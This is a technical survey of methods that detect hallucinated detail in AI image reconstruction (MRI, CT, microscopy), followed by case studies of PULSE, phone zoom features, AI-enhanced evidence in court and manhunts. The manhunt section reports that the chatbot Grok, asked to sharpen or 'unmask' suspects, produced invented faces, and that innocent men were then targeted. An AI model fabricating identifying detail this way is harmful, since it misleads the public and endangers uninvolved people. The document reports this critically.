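Bhadra and colleagues tested the null-space maps on simulated single-coil MRI with 3x acceleration. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain scans and compared it with total variation and with an untrained network fitted to each scan. They then measured SSIM in the regions the maps flagged.

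| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children, from an epilepsy surgery study | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's large lead disappeared on the children's scans. The two methods that had learned nothing from adult brains did slightly better on the children than on the adults, so the children's scans were probably not inherently harder to reconstruct. The U-Net had filled in adult anatomy where the data gave no information.

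The null-space maps also separated errors caused by the prior from other errors. In one image, all three methods produced the same false structure. It appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because it came from a disturbance the group had added to the measurements.

The maps rely on the matrix A⁺A, which has over ten billion entries for an image of 320 by 320 pixels. A single-coil MRI simulation can use Fourier transforms instead of building the matrix, but other systems need approximations. Users must also choose how large an error must be before it is flagged. Bhadra and colleagues kept the strongest 5% of each processed map and dropped small patches, so even a very good image can have flagged regions.

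### Comparing the information in the data and the prior

Two Princeton researchers found a way to do without the true image. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, ask how strongly the data and the prior each hold a pixel at its estimated value. The measure is Fisher information, the curvature of the log-probability around the estimate, and for a bell curve it is 1 divided by the variance. Their score for each pixel is

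ΔF = (information from the prior) − (information from the data)

A positive score, ΔF, marks a prior-dominated pixel. The pixel from the first section has a prior variance of 1, so the prior supplies 1 unit of information. When the noise variance is 0.25, the data supply 1/0.25 = 4 units, and ΔF is 1 − 4 = −3. When the noise variance is 9, the data supply 0.11 units, and ΔF is 0.89. The weight w in that section was the data's share of the total information, which is 4/5 in the first case and 0.11/1.11 in the second, so ΔF is positive when w is below one half.

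The usual alternative is to report the variance of the estimate, but this can be the same for a pixel determined mostly by data and one determined entirely by the prior. For example, a pixel with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25 has a posterior variance of 0.2, and so does a pixel with no data and a prior variance of 0.2. Their ΔF scores are −3 and 5, respectively.

For a large image, the full matrix of curvatures, H, is too big to compute, so Sampson and Melchior estimate only its diagonal, which has one entry per pixel. They multiply H by a vector z of random +1s and −1s, without writing H out, and then multiply the result by z entry by entry. For two pixels, the first entry is H₁₁ + H₁₂z₁z₂. Since z₁z₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average over many random vectors approaches H₁₁. On a laptop, this took about 1 millisecond for the data and 260 milliseconds for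 the prior.

Sampson and Melchior used as their prior a diffusion model trained on the shapes of about 600,000 galaxies from a Japanese telescope's survey. They deleted the right half of a galaxy image and reconstructed it, and the score correctly marked most of that half as prior-dominated. On the complete image, the data dominated in the bright centre and the prior in the faint outskirts.

However, in the deleted half, the score was weaker near the galaxy's centre than at the edge, because the model was confident that the outskirts are dark and unsure about the centre. With no data, ΔF is the prior's information, so it is close to zero where the prior is vague, which is where the reconstruction is most like a guess. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the measurement supports the pixel.

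Using only the diagonal causes a more serious problem. Suppose the two-pixel camera records the sum with a noise variance of 0.01, and each pixel has a prior variance of 1. The data supply 100 units of information about each pixel taken alone, so ΔF is −99 for both, and neither is flagged. But the data contain no information about the difference between the pixels. Sampson and Melchior justify using only the diagonal by saying that links between pixels are typically weak in imaging. That is reasonable for a photograph with a little blur, but in accelerated MRI every skipped line affects the whole image. With one coil, the diagonal from the data is the same at every pixel, so it can't show where the missing lines matter.

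The method also needs a prior that a computer can evaluate and differentiate, and it amplifies any errors in that prior. An ordinary end-to-end network has no separate prior to evaluate.

### Interval networks and disagreement between networks

Another approach estimates how wrong a network might be at each pixel. *Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) starts with a trained network and replaces each parameter with a range that includes the original value. If a parameter of 2 becomes the range 1.9 to 2.2, an input of 3 gives 5.7 to 6.6 instead of 6. Carrying the ranges through all the layers produces a lower and an upper image, and the gap between them at each pixel is the estimated uncertainty.

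Training adjusts the ranges using two penalties. The first is the squared distance from the interval to any true value outside it. The second is β times the interval's width, which keeps the intervals from growing without limit. Training settles where widening an interval would raise the second penalty as much as it lowers the first, which happens when true values overshoot each end by β/2 on average. At most a fraction 1/(2λ) of them can then overshoot an end by λβ or more. In *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty*, Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021) show that an interval widened by λβ at each end therefore contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ. With β = 0.002, as in one of their experiments, widening each end by 0.02 gives a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds only for data like those in training,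 and only if training has reached its optimum.

Interval networks need about twice as much computation as the original network. Monte Carlo dropout, a common alternative, runs one network at least ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, compared both methods with a network that estimates its own variance. They deliberately disturbed the inputs, as in the earlier stability tests, or added something unfamiliar, such as the silhouette of a dove in a CT scan. The table shows the correlation between the change in uncertainty and the affected area, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

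| Method | Denoising, disturbed input | Denoising, unfamiliar noise | CT, disturbed input | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance output | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Interval networks did best in three of the four tests, but the tests were easier than real use. The group compared the uncertainty with and without the dove, whereas a hospital would have only the scan with the dove and would need to notice the raised uncertainty among all the other uncertain places. The CT test images also came from a single patient.

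A third option is to measure how much separately trained networks disagree, as Weigert and colleagues did on their microscope images. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, a survey of a neighbouring field, calls such a group a deep ensemble and notes the burden of training and storing every network. One can also measure the spread among several images drawn from a single diffusion model, which the section on generative models covers.

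As Weigert and colleagues conceded, the networks could all make the same mistake. A sum shows how much of the error their disagreement can miss:

average squared error = (average output − truth)² + spread of the outputs

Suppose five networks learned from the same pictures, all with the bright pixel on the left, and a two-pixel camera records a sum of 10. The networks estimate the left pixel as 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2, which have a variance of 0.02. If the true image is (2, 8), their average squared error on that pixel is 36.02. Disagreement between the networks accounts for only 0.02 of this, and the other 36 comes from their shared training set. Adding more networks would measure the variance more precisely but would not reveal the error from the training set.

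Comparing reconstructions from networks with different designs doesn't necessarily reveal false detail. Muckley and colleagues report that in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, the Neurospin and ATB networks both added false vessels beside the same disturbed area of a brain scan. The two teams worked separately but used the same training data. Someone comparing the two images might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the vessels were real. *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction* makes a similar point about methods that vary their inputs or parameters, which probably underestimate the uncertainty due to gaps in the training data.

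### Calibrated intervals

Any of these uncertainty estimates can be too small. Conformal prediction corrects them by checking them against examples with known answers. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, adapted the idea to images. The steps are:

1. Train a network that returns an estimate for each pixel and a distance below and above it. The best variant in their tests was quantile regression, in which the network learns the values that the truth falls below 5% and 95% of the time.
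2. Set aside n images whose true versions are known and which played no part in training.
3. Multiply all the distances by a common factor λ, and count the share of true pixel values that fall outside the intervals.
4. Add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and choose the smallest λ for which the total is no more than α.

The user chooses α, the share of pixels that may fall outside their intervals, and δ, the risk that an unlucky set of calibration images makes the guarantee fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain on average at least a share 1 − α of the pixels in a new image from the same distribution. This guarantee holds for any network, though a bad network's intervals become wide. The conformal risk control in the microscope rescans is similar, but it has no δ, and its guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over images.

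For 4x accelerated knee scans, the group set α and δ to 0.1 and calibrated on 3,474 slices. This gives a margin of 1.8%, so the intervals could miss about 8.2% of the calibration pixels. With only 100 images, the margin would be 10.7%, which is more than the 10% allowed. The group used a tighter formula in its experiments. A false detail in one knee image had high uncertainty. In microscope images of a fly's brain, the intervals shrank to zero at every fourth pixel, where the coarse input already contained the exact value.

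As in the microscope rescans, the guarantee holds only on average across pixels. In the one-pixel example with a noise variance of 9, the estimate is 5.5, and a correct 90% interval runs from 3.9 to 7.1. A rare lesion with a true value of 10 lies outside this interval, but the interval is still valid because a 90% guarantee allows 10% of pixels to fall outside their intervals.

Angelopoulos and colleagues recognised this and added a check that sorts the pixels into four groups by interval width and compares the share of misses in each group. Quantile regression did best on this check in the knee scans. But in a slice of 320 by 320 pixels, each group holds about 25,600 pixels, so a lesion of a few hundred pixels can still go unnoticed.

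The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose the intervals miss 5% of the pixels in ordinary slices and 55% in slices with an unusual disease, and a tenth of the calibration slices have the disease. The average miss rate is 10%, as promised. At a specialist clinic where half the slices have the disease, the same intervals miss 30%, with no warning on the screen. Oala and colleagues objected in 2020 that the assumption behind conformal prediction rarely holds in practice, but their bound also requires the new data to resemble the training data.

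Several later papers make the intervals narrower. *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (2023) extends the calibration to diffusion models and minimises the average width, and *QUTCC* (2025) reports narrower intervals without losing coverage. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026), quantile regression gave maps that followed the actual errors in a brain scan, while a simpler method marked the whole rim of the brain as uncertain.

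Pixel intervals also give little information about shapes. If both pixels of the two-pixel camera have intervals from 1 to 9, the intervals allow (9, 9), which contradicts the measured sum. Some later methods therefore calibrate larger units. *CHEM* uses wavelet coefficients, which describe local textures and edges, and scores a network by how far the true coefficients fall outside their intervals. For the lesion above, the equivalent score would be 10 − 7.1 = 2.9. The score requires the true images, so it can be used to compare networks but not to check a patient's scan. In the paper's experiments, networks with similar accuracy could have different scores.

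*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) argues that pixel intervals don't directly show how errors affect later tasks, such as a diagnosis. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) instead calibrates an interval for a quantity computed from the image and uses its width to decide when the scan can stop. A wide interval leads to more measurement, which is the right response when the image depends mainly on the prior, provided that the patient resembles the calibration cases.

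### Comparing patches with a full scan

Needing a reference image is less of a problem for manufacturers and regulators, who can test a reconstruction method on complete scans before it reaches patients. Kc and colleagues at the FDA designed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) for such tests. It compares small patches of the output with the same patches of a reference image, usually from a complete scan.

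For each pair of patches, the software calculates the strengths a and b of the wave patterns that make up the two pictures, and sorts them into rings from coarse to fine. The agreement in a ring is

FRC = Σ ab* / √(Σ|a|² · Σ|b|²)

where b* is the complex conjugate of b. The value is 1 if the patterns match and near 0 if they are unrelated. If the output contains the true pattern plus an equally strong false one, FRC is 1/√2, or 0.71, and it falls below 0.5 once the false pattern is more than about 1.7 times as strong as the true one.

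Fourier ring correlation (FRC) is typically high for coarse detail and drops for fine detail, where noise dominates even in two good scans of the same patient. The software finds the scale at which the curve first drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI, and flags the patch if that scale is too coarse. To set this limit, the group marked known hallucinations in a few images and chose a scale slightly finer than the finest at which any of their curves had dropped below the fixed level. For fourfold enlargement of CT images, the coarse input keeps about 25% of the frequency range, and the group set the limit at about 32%.

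| Test | Method | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth images as in training | SRGAN | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth images as in training | SR-WGAN | 4.2% |
| CT, sharper images | SRGAN | 6.5% |
| CT, sharper images | SR-WGAN | 7.5% |
| MRI, nearly complete data | Standard Fourier method | 1.0% |
| MRI, 2x | Standard Fourier method | 11.2% |
| MRI, 3x | Standard Fourier method | 30.6% |
| MRI, 3x | U-Net | 21.9% |
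| MRI, 3x | Total variation | 21.4% |

The share of flagged patches nearly doubled when the CT networks received sharper images than they had been trained on. SR-WGAN, the newer of the two, had better PSNR and SSIM scores but more flags, although Kc and colleagues say that some of the flags may be false alarms. In one flagged patch, SRGAN had turned fat into air, which could mislead radiologists because they learn to look for small amounts of air where it shouldn't be. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged MRI patches found some anomaly in the great majority of them. The U-Net's 3x images scored better than those from nearly complete data on the hallucination index, a whole-image measure covered in the section on generative models.

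The CT images used to test sFRC all came from one patient, including the five that the group used to set the limit, and the MRI test had only four images. Nobody marked all the hallucinations in the test images, so the share that sFRC misses is unknown. On one CT slice it missed several that it flagged in neighbouring slices. In the MRI test, its flags mostly overlapped with the null-space maps, but each method missed something that the other found, and both missed a region with distorted folds in the brain's surface.

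The limit also strongly affects what sFRC flags. For a recent CT method working from 36 views, sFRC flagged nothing with the limit at 32% of the frequency range. With the limit at 48% and smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and the medical officer confirmed errors such as altered bowel and merged soft tissue.

A flag means only that the patch disagrees with the reference. On the smooth CT images, 36.8% of patches from interpolation, which blurs the image but invents very little, were flagged, ten times SRGAN's share. These percentages therefore can't rank methods by how many plausible errors they make, the kind that Granstedt and colleagues count as hallucinations. The formula can also miss a loss of contrast. FRC is still 1 when the output has every pattern in a ring at half its true strength, so a lesion that fades evenly may not be flagged.

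### What each method needs

The table covers use on a new image, after any training and calibration.

| Method | True image needed | Forward model needed | Guarantee | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination maps | Yes, for null-space errors | Yes | None; the split of the error is exact | A missing structure where the output has no null part |
| Fisher-information comparison | No | Yes, and a differentiable prior | None | Missing information about combinations of pixels, as in MRI |
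| Interval networks and disagreement | No | No | Interval networks: coverage on data like the training data. Disagreement: none | Errors that come from the shared training set |
| Conformal intervals | No | No | Average share of pixels covered, for data like the calibration data | Small, rare structures; distribution shift |
| sFRC | Yes | No | None | Evenly faded detail; errors finer than the chosen limit |

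## Super-resolution of faces, phone photographs and evidence, 2020–2026

A scanner manufacturer can compare an accelerated scan with a complete one, but someone who enlarges a face from a security camera usually has no sharper image to compare it with. They can only shrink the enlarged picture and see whether it matches the original, and enlargements showing very different people can all match.

### Many faces for one thumbnail

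When a program enlarges each side of a picture 8 times, each input pixel corresponds to 64 output pixels and records roughly their average. If output pixels could only be black or white, a mid-grey input pixel would match any patch with 32 of each, and there are about 1.8 billion billion such patches. Real pixels have many more than two levels, so even more patches would fit. At 64 times per side, each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels.

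Most of these patches look like static, so a program can rule them out. That leaves the feasible set, which is all the realistic pictures that could have produced the input. For a face of 16 by 16 pixels, this set still includes pictures of many different people.

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built a program that searches for a member of this set. It relies on StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The search works as follows:

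1. Pick a random list of numbers and let StyleGAN make a face from it.
2. Shrink the face to the size of the input and measure the difference between the two.
3. Adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat 100 times, which takes about five seconds, and accept the face if the remaining difference is below a small tolerance.

The group also had to keep the search among realistic faces, so PULSE considers only lists of 512 numbers whose squares add up to about 512. StyleGAN's random lists nearly always have this property. Each number comes from a bell curve around zero, so zero is its most probable value, but a list close to all zeros practically never occurs. A search that simply preferred probable numbers would drift towards such lists, on which StyleGAN had hardly any training.

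At 8x enlargement, 40 raters scored the pictures from 1 to 5. PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs, while FSRGAN, the best competing program, averaged 2.92. But PULSE was less accurate than ordinary interpolation, which only blurs. Its PSNR was 22.0 decibels against 23.4, or nearly 40% more squared error. The perception-distortion trade-off predicts this combination of high ratings and low accuracy. At 64x, PULSE's faces scored higher than the real photographs on an automatic measure of naturalness.

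PULSE produced visibly different faces from different starting numbers, and all of them shrank to the same thumbnail. Menon and colleagues later added a model card to the paper, in which they correctly concluded that the program makes imaginary people and "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image".

### Barack Obama as a white man

In June 2020 a tool based on PULSE turned a pixelated but still recognisable portrait of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. VICE reported that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, ran PULSE himself and found the same problem. Pixelated pictures of the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu also came out as white women.

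A thumbnail doesn't fully determine skin colour, because a pixel's brightness depends on both the skin and the light. Skin that reflects 30% of a strong light looks the same as skin that reflects 60% of a light half as strong. Which of the two the model reconstructs then depends on its prior.

Menon and colleagues first wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", as SciLogs' *New AI is amazing at depixelating images* quotes them. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead. He used the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated image of Obama but started the search from different random places, and got more varied faces, including more that were not white, according to The Verge's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

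The group then tested several explanations and published the results in a revised paper. Changing the length of the lists that PULSE searches made no difference, and neither did many random starts. To see whether StyleGAN had no matching faces for some groups, they ran PULSE on a more balanced collection, with 100 pictures per group. PULSE found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87% and 90.2% of faces in the other groups. They concluded that a lack of matching faces was not the main cause. But the test is weak, because it counts a white face found for a Black person's thumbnail as a success.

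The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black. They also explain that other searches can find more variety by loosening the limits on StyleGAN's input values. With loose enough limits, StyleGAN can reproduce almost any picture, even one of a cat, but nothing then ensures a realistic face. Klingemann's search may have had looser limits than PULSE's, which would explain the conflicting results on random starts.

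A small calculation suggests that the generator and the search can both contribute. Suppose a thumbnail is three times as likely to come from a Black face as from a white one. With StyleGAN's proportions, the weights are 72.6 for white and 3 × 10.1 = 30.3 for Black. A program that draws faces in proportion to their probability would return a white face about 2.4 times as often as a Black one, and a program that always picks the more probable group would return a white face every time. The generator's imbalance causes the bias, and the search can turn a frequent error into a constant one. (PULSE does neither exactly, since it starts at random and moves towards a match.)

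With equal numbers of Black and white faces in the generator, the odds of a Black face would be three to one. That would be a large improvement, but one picture in four would still show a white face, and the other three would show a Black man other than Obama.

In TWIML AI's *Bias in AI*, a podcast host wonders why some people care so much whether the algorithm or the data is biased. The host adds that a designer could reduce bias in the results without changing the data, for example by further constraining the search. The host's doubt seems justified for someone who only wants to use the tool. The standard test collection had also hidden the problem, because almost 90% of its faces were white and PULSE had never failed to find a match on it.

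### The moon on a Samsung phone

PULSE was a research program, but by 2023 enlargement with learned detail was a selling point of ordinary phones. In March of that year a Reddit user, ibreakphotos, blurred a picture of the moon until the detail was gone, showed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The photograph had detail that the blurred picture lacked, as PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) describes. In a second test, reported by The Verge, parts of the picture were pure white, and the phone covered them with moon-like texture. This test is stronger evidence because those parts contained no texture to recover.

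Samsung (2023) answered within days. Since the Galaxy S21 series, its Scene Optimizer feature has been able to recognise the moon as the user takes a picture. By Samsung's account, the phone then combines several exposures into one brighter, less noisy image, and a neural network removes the remaining noise and "enhances" the details. According to Android Authority, Samsung also told a technology site that it "does not apply any image overlaying" and pointed out that users can switch the feature off.

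The statement about overlays may well be true, but it doesn't rule out detail that came from training. The Xerox scanners pasted stored patches onto the page, but a network doesn't need to, because what it has learned about the moon is in its parameters.

The moon is an unusually safe subject for such a network because it always turns nearly the same side to the Earth. The detail that the phone adds is therefore usually about right, even though it comes mainly from the prior. But the owner can't use the photograph to judge what the lens recorded, since photographing a picture of the moon with no detail gives a similar result. Samsung also promised to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it. That would make the Reddit test harder to repeat, but the detail in photographs of the real moon would still come mainly from the prior.

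### Zooming a hundredfold on the Pixel 10

In August 2025 Google introduced Pro Res Zoom, which extends the zoom on Pixel 10 Pro phones to 100x. In *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, Google says Pro Res Zoom uses the first diffusion model to run in its camera app, and recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks.

The phone's 5x telephoto camera has a 48-megapixel sensor. At 100x, the picture comes from one twentieth of the sensor's width and height, which is about 400 by 300 pixels, or 120,000 in total. Software has to supply the rest of a full-size photograph.

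Up to 30x, Google uses an older method, Super Res Zoom. According to Android Authority, it combines several frames, each shifted by less than a pixel, to recover real extra detail. The shifted frames are additional measurements, so they reduce the missing information as described in the first section. The diffusion model has no such measurements and fills in detail based on patterns in its training data.

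The Verge's *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* (2025) reports that the phone saves the enhanced version alongside the original, and that the model enhances everything except any people it detects. Android Authority showed why people are a special risk by enlarging one face in eight separate runs of the same diffusion method. The results differed in the eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and face shape.

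Text and machines have no such protection. Android Authority noted that one early 100x sample of a passenger jet had extremely thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to its wing. A user's test reported by PhoneArena produced text unrelated to the text in the original photograph. Reviewers and users picked these examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. No published test in these accounts compares the zoomed pictures with close-up photographs, which would be a fairly simple way to estimate how often these errors occur.

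Google also attaches Content Credentials, a record of how a file was made, in a format set by the industry group C2PA. Google (2025) built them into its camera and photo apps, and every picture from the Pixel 10 carries them, whether or not AI changed it, according to BGR's *Google's Pixel 10 Is Loaded With AI Photo Features*. The record can show that a model worked on the photograph, but not which letters on a sign the sensor recorded. It is attached to the file, so a screenshot of the picture does not include it.

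### The case for a pleasing photograph

Phone makers can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that phones have combined exposures, brightened faces and sharpened edges for years, and that pictures are heavily processed even with every optional feature off. Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera, told The Verge that "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts." In Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), the reviewer asks whether it matters how a phone made a picture if the owner likes the result. PhoneArena's *Concluded* defends Samsung similarly, distinguishing a photo of the moon from an image of it.

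This seems right for a holiday picture of a heron, because nobody measures anything from it and the owner knows what the bird looked like.

Reynolds is right that the artifacts are different, but the difference also makes errors harder to spot. Conventional zoom at 100x gave pictures so bad that nobody would trust a small detail in them. Granstedt and colleagues would call such a failure an ordinary artifact, because the viewer can see it. A generative model produces a neat picture from the same inadequate data, and its errors are much more often hallucinations.

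The manufacturers' argument therefore holds only as long as nobody relies on a detail in the picture to establish a fact, such as a number plate, the brand of an object or a person's identity. It fails especially when the viewer was not there and doesn't know that a model drew the detail. Google partly concedes this by excluding people. The owner of the phone can't rule out such uses, because a pleasing photograph may later become evidence.

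### A ten-second video in court

In 2024 a court in Washington State had to decide in State v. Puloka whether a jury could see AI-enhanced video. The defendant claimed self-defence in a 2021 shooting outside a sports bar that killed three people. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone and shared the clip on Snapchat. According to court documents cited in KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, the defence's expert had enhanced seven videos with at least one AI tool. The defence wanted to show the jury the enhanced version of at least the bystander's clip.

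Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the jury would see the original video anyway because it was already in evidence. The defence's expert considered the original too coarse and blurred. The enhanced version was made with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program popular with film-makers. An expert for the prosecution objected that no forensic video expert had reviewed the program's method. The expert also objected that the enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, which means the software estimated 15 of every 16.

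Ordinary interpolation also adds pixels, so the number of pixels alone is not a strong objection to the AI tool. But an analyst can write down an interpolation rule and work out what it does to an edge, and nobody in court could do that for the AI tool. Criminal Legal News reports that even the defence's expert did not know what videos the tool had learned from. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that the prosecution's expert said the tool created an "illusion of clarity", while the defence dismissed such objections as overblown.

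Washington courts apply the Frye standard, under which a judge admits a novel scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The defence had to show that Topaz met this standard. Film-makers use Topaz widely, but according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. On 29 March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video, warning of "a confusion of the issues and a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and of a trial within the trial about how the model worked.

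The court did not find that any particular detail was false. It didn't need to, because true and invented details look equally convincing in a reconstruction that a jury can't check. The decision comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges, and a tool that forensic analysts had tested and accepted might pass the same standard. That could take some time, since most consumer enhancement tools have never been forensically validated, according to Criminal Legal News.

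### Suspects, officers and a bass guitar

Courts have rules for excluding AI-enhanced pictures from evidence, but during a manhunt anyone can make one and publish it within minutes, and many people have done so since 2025.

In September 2025 the FBI released blurred stair-camera pictures of the man it wanted to question about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that the results showed a different person, and a later request for better quality produced a lookalike of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", then added a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW compared that picture with the FBI's and found a wristwatch that was not in the original, a meaningless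 symbol on the cap and a distorted flag on the shirt.

Before the arrest, the false pictures showed the public the wrong face. One made the 22-year-old suspect look much older, according to CBS News. After the arrest, people on TikTok and X compared an altered picture with the police photograph, saw correctly that the faces differed, and suggested that the police had the wrong man. Comparing two pictures is normally a sound way to check a claim, but it failed here because the viewers mistook a model's guess for what the camera had recorded.

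In the other cases a mask hid part of the face from the camera. In January 2026 a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and users asked Grok to "unmask" the officer in a still from a witness's video. No algorithm can recover a mouth or a chin from the pixels of a mask, so the lower half of the face came from the prior alone. The invented face spread with a name attached, and at least two men with that name, neither of them connected with the shooting, became targets of public anger, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Hany Farid, a digital image analysis specialist at Berkeley, told NPR that such pictures may be clear and still be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". Weeks later, according to Gizmodo, users asked Grok to unmask a figure recorded by an Arizona woman's doorbell camera.

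Giving police an invented face is worse than giving them none. As a rough estimate, if one adult in 10,000 resembles it, more than 25,000 people in the United States do. The person the police want may not be among them, because the picture contains little information about that person.

During a manhunt in December 2025, officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of the pictures they were releasing could lead to more misidentifications, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. But enhanced images have also fooled institutions. In January 2026 the cable channel MS NOW aired an AI-enhanced portrait of Alex Pretti, a protester whom border agents had killed in Minneapolis, that made his shoulders broader. The channel said it had found the picture on the internet and had not noticed the alteration, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*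 (2026). A US senator displayed an enhanced frame of the same shooting, in which one of the agents had no head, during a speech on the Senate floor, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula.

That frame shows how data consistency can mislead. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* notes that its general shapes match the blurred video. Genuine footage shows Pretti falling beside an agent with a handgun. But the model had turned a boot into something like a jagged rock and deformed the body of a kneeling agent. The picture was roughly true because its broad outline came from the video, but viewers could not tell from the picture alone which parts had been recorded.

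Police forces have also posted AI-altered photographs. In September 2026 the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-altered picture that the office had posted to identify people connected with a break-in, and ended the practice (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*). The same week, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass guitar worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars. A staff member had used AI to improve the focus, and the tool put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the instrument. Police rules already required staff to label AI-altered pictures. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, brought the case to light, and News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) summarises its reporting.

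Members of the public caught the false logo because the price in the caption was too high for a Squier. Someone caught the Xerox error in a similar way, because a column of figures was out of order. A picture of an unknown suspect rarely comes with a fact that could contradict it. The bass was also back in the shop, so the police could have photographed it again.

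## Generative models as priors, 2021–2026

PULSE, the face program in the previous section, searched for a single face that matched its thumbnail. A diffusion model can instead draw many images that fit a measurement, in proportion to their probability, which statisticians call posterior sampling. The model serves as the prior, and engineers can train it on finished images alone and use the forward model only at reconstruction. One trained model can therefore work with any sampling pattern.

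### From noise to an image

In training, engineers add noise of many strengths to clean images, and the network learns to estimate the clean image behind each noisy one. Because it trains for the smallest squared error, its estimate tends towards the posterior mean, here the average of the possible clean images. Reconstruction then takes these steps:

1. Fill the picture with random noise.
2. Let the network estimate the clean image, and move the picture a little towards that estimate.
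3. Pass the picture through the forward model, compare the result with the measurement, and move the picture a little to reduce the mismatch.
4. Add a small amount of fresh noise.
5. Repeat hundreds of times, with less noise each time.

Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, write one round as

new x = x + η [ s(x) + Aᵀ(y − Ax) / (σ² + γ²) ] + √(2η) · (fresh noise)

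Here η is the step size, σ² is the noise variance of the measurement, and γ² is an extra term that keeps the correction small at first and then shrinks to zero. Aᵀ turns the data mismatch back into an image. The score s(x) is the direction in which the image's probability increases fastest. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) derives the formula that connects the score to the network. In this setting, s(x) is the estimated clean image minus x, divided by the variance of the noise still in the picture.

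The single pixel in the first section had a prior around 5 and a reading of 10 with a noise variance of 9. The prior pulls the pixel's value x toward 5 with strength 5 − x, and the measurement pulls it toward 10 with strength (10 − x)/9. The two cancel at 5.5, the same weighted average as before. The fresh noise keeps the pixel moving around this value, so repeated runs end at different values, with a variance equal to the posterior variance of 0.9.

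### How the balance shifts to the prior

The formula weighs prior and measurement correctly if the software uses the right noise level. If an accurate reading of 10 has a noise variance of 0.25 but the software assumes a variance of 9, the correction is 36 times too weak, and the samples centre on 5.5 instead of 9.

Many programs don't base the weight on the noise level. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) introduced DPS, a widely used method. According to *Think Twice Before You Act* (2024), DPS multiplies the correction by a constant the user chooses and divides it by the size of the current mismatch. The user's constant therefore affects how much of the image comes from the prior.

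The correction is also approximate. The forward model connects the measurement to the clean image, but during the process the software has only a noisy one. An exact correction would average over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one, an integral that *Constrained Particle Seeking* (2026) calls intractable. DPS instead uses the network's single estimate, the average of those images.

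Suppose a noisy two-pixel picture is equally likely to become (9, 1) or (1, 9), and a sensor has read the left pixel as 9, with a noise variance of 1. DPS compares the reading with the average of the two images, (5, 5), which matches neither. Its correction points in the right direction but is 16 times too strong before DPS divides it by the mismatch. The user can choose a small constant to compensate, but that constant may be too small later, when only one image remains possible and the estimate is accurate. *Solving General Noisy Inverse Problem via Posterior Sampling* (2024) likewise finds that the DPS correction is accurate only in the later stages. In one of its enlargement examples, the paper's own method already produced a rough chicken at an early step, when the DPS picture was still blank.

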